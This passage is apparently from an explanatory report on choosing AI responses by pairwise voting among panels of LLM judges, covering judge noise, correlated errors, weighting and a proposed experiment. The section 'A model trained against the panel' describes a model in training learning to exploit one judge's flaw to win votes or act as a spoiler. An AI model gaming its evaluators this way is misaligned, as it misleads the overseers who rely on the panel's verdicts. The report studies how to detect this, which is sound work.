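| 4 to 1 | 1.3% | 8% |
| 5 to 0 | 0.1% | 2% |

Narrow votes are also more likely when two responses are close in quality, which is when judges reverse themselves most often. The first row may therefore be too optimistic.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 runs matched the majority of 50 runs 95% of the time on average. For 16 responses and five judges, five runs take 6,000 comparisons and 11 runs take 13,200. An operator can make fewer comparisons by repeating only the pairs with a margin of 1 and adding the new verdicts to the old ones. The operator should choose this rule before seeing the results, to avoid repeating only the comparisons that went against a favored response.

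*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes two checks of a judge's consistency that need no human labels. One measures how much the judge's verdicts change when the order of the two responses is reversed, and the other counts how many verdicts would have to change to fit a single ranking.

Brocai and Becker argue that such checks give too much weight to close pairs, where a mistake matters little. In their tests, Gemma-3-4B picked the same school text in both orders only 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano did so 78% of the time. Yet Gemma's ranking matched teachers' ratings almost as well, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.69. Noise may therefore often change which response wins without making the winner much worse.

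To test for spoilers, an operator should remove responses and recompute the winner from the saved verdicts. If the judges compare the remaining responses again after each removal, noise in their verdicts can change the winner, which can look like a spoiler effect.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes can produce a winner that is stable but bad. If three of five judges overrate confident answers, a confident wrong answer may beat every alternative by 3 to 2. It is then the Condorcet winner, and removing losing responses will not change the result.

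Judges from different companies still tend to make mistakes on the same responses. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three carried about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

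Errors were much less correlated between these leading models and smaller open-weight ones. A mixed panel of 11 judges carried as much information as 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. It therefore makes sense to choose a panel by its accuracy on trusted labels, not by diversity alone.

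Ayyagari's results also suggest that checking one judge repeatedly isn't enough. Of 15 expected results between pairs of models, 12 held in every run of the main judge, but only 8 held for every judge that evaluated them.

Giving reliable judges more weight may help. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if judges differ in reliability but count equally, more data can make the ranking more confidently wrong.

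Ranked pairs and the Schulze method also work with weighted margins, and responses outside the Smith set still can't affect the winner as long as the weights are fixed. But if the system estimates new weights from each set of responses, adding a losing response can change the weights and therefore the winner.

### A model trained against the panel

During training, a model produces varied responses, judges rank them, and training makes the features of highly ranked responses more common. If most judges favor a feature for a bad reason, training can spread it just as it would spread a real improvement.

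Under pairwise voting, a response that benefits from a flaw in one judge gains only that judge's vote in each comparison, but one vote can be enough when the other judges are divided. If the response would otherwise lose to the current winner by 3 to 2, switching one judge's vote makes it win by 3 to 2.

The response then belongs to the Smith set because it beats one of the set's members. It may win, or it may act as a spoiler by losing but changing which other response wins. Independence of Smith-dominated alternatives doesn't prevent this because it covers only responses outside the set, and no voting guarantee corrects wrong verdicts.

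*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) distinguishes exploits that depend on a particular answer from those that depend on the answer's form. Only the second kind carries over to prompts outside the training set, so it could affect the fields of candidate responses for many different prompts.

Changing the voting rule can't solve this problem. An operator should regularly check accuracy against trusted labels during training, and stop training or change the judges if the panel's approval rises while accuracy falls.

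### An experiment to compare the rules

Researchers could extend the earlier plan for counting missing Condorcet winners to compare voting rules and test whether protection against spoilers reduces accuracy. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) offers a useful design, in which researchers saved sets of responses to questions with known answers and applied different selection rules to the same sets. Choosing the response that the judge ranked first gave 69.0% accuracy, 5.2 percentage points more than choosing the most common answer. Combining the judge's rankings with how common each answer was gave about 71%.

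For open-ended writing, the experiment could use SummEval, which Qian and colleagues also used. It has 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, all rated by people. Five judges would need 120,000 comparisons to cover it once on a single criterion.

The experiment would have six steps:

1. For each prompt, save 16 responses, the judges' verdicts on every pair in both orders, and a separate score from each judge for each response.
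2. Find the winner under ranked pairs, the Schulze method, Split Cycle, the Borda count and the mean score. Use the same tie-breaking order throughout, and record all of Split Cycle's winners as well.
3. Remove each losing response in turn and record whether the winner changes. Count separately the cases where the response that wins without the removed one also beats it head-to-head.
4. Draw eight of the 16 responses at random and add each of the others in turn. Separate newcomers that win from those that change the winner but lose.
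5. Compare every winner with the trusted labels, and count how often a change replaces a good response with a bad one or the reverse.
6. As controls, rerun the judges on some unchanged fields, and show them some whole fields with and without a losing response.

Two results from earlier sections can be used to test the software. The mean score should never produce a spoiler, and neither should ranked pairs, the Schulze method or Split Cycle when the field has a Condorcet winner. The open questions are how often losing responses change the winner in practice, and whether the mean score selects worse responses than the voting rules do.

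Differences in accuracy between voting rules may be hard to detect. The accuracy of two rules can differ by at most the share of prompts on which they choose different responses, and measuring that share requires no labels. That share is probably small for ranked pairs and the Schulze method.

Suppose that on 6% of prompts, one rule picks a correct response and the other an incorrect one. An evaluation would need about 4,700 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy at the 5% significance level, or about 1,200 prompts for a two-point difference. With 4,700 prompts, five judges would make 5.6 million comparisons. Five reward models would produce only 376,000 scores, which could supply both the rankings and the averages.

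The same method could test a model during training. At regular intervals, researchers would add one of its new responses to a fixed field of responses from the original model. They would then record how often the new response enters the Smith set and how often it is correct. If it enters more often but is correct less often, the model is probably learning to exploit the panel.
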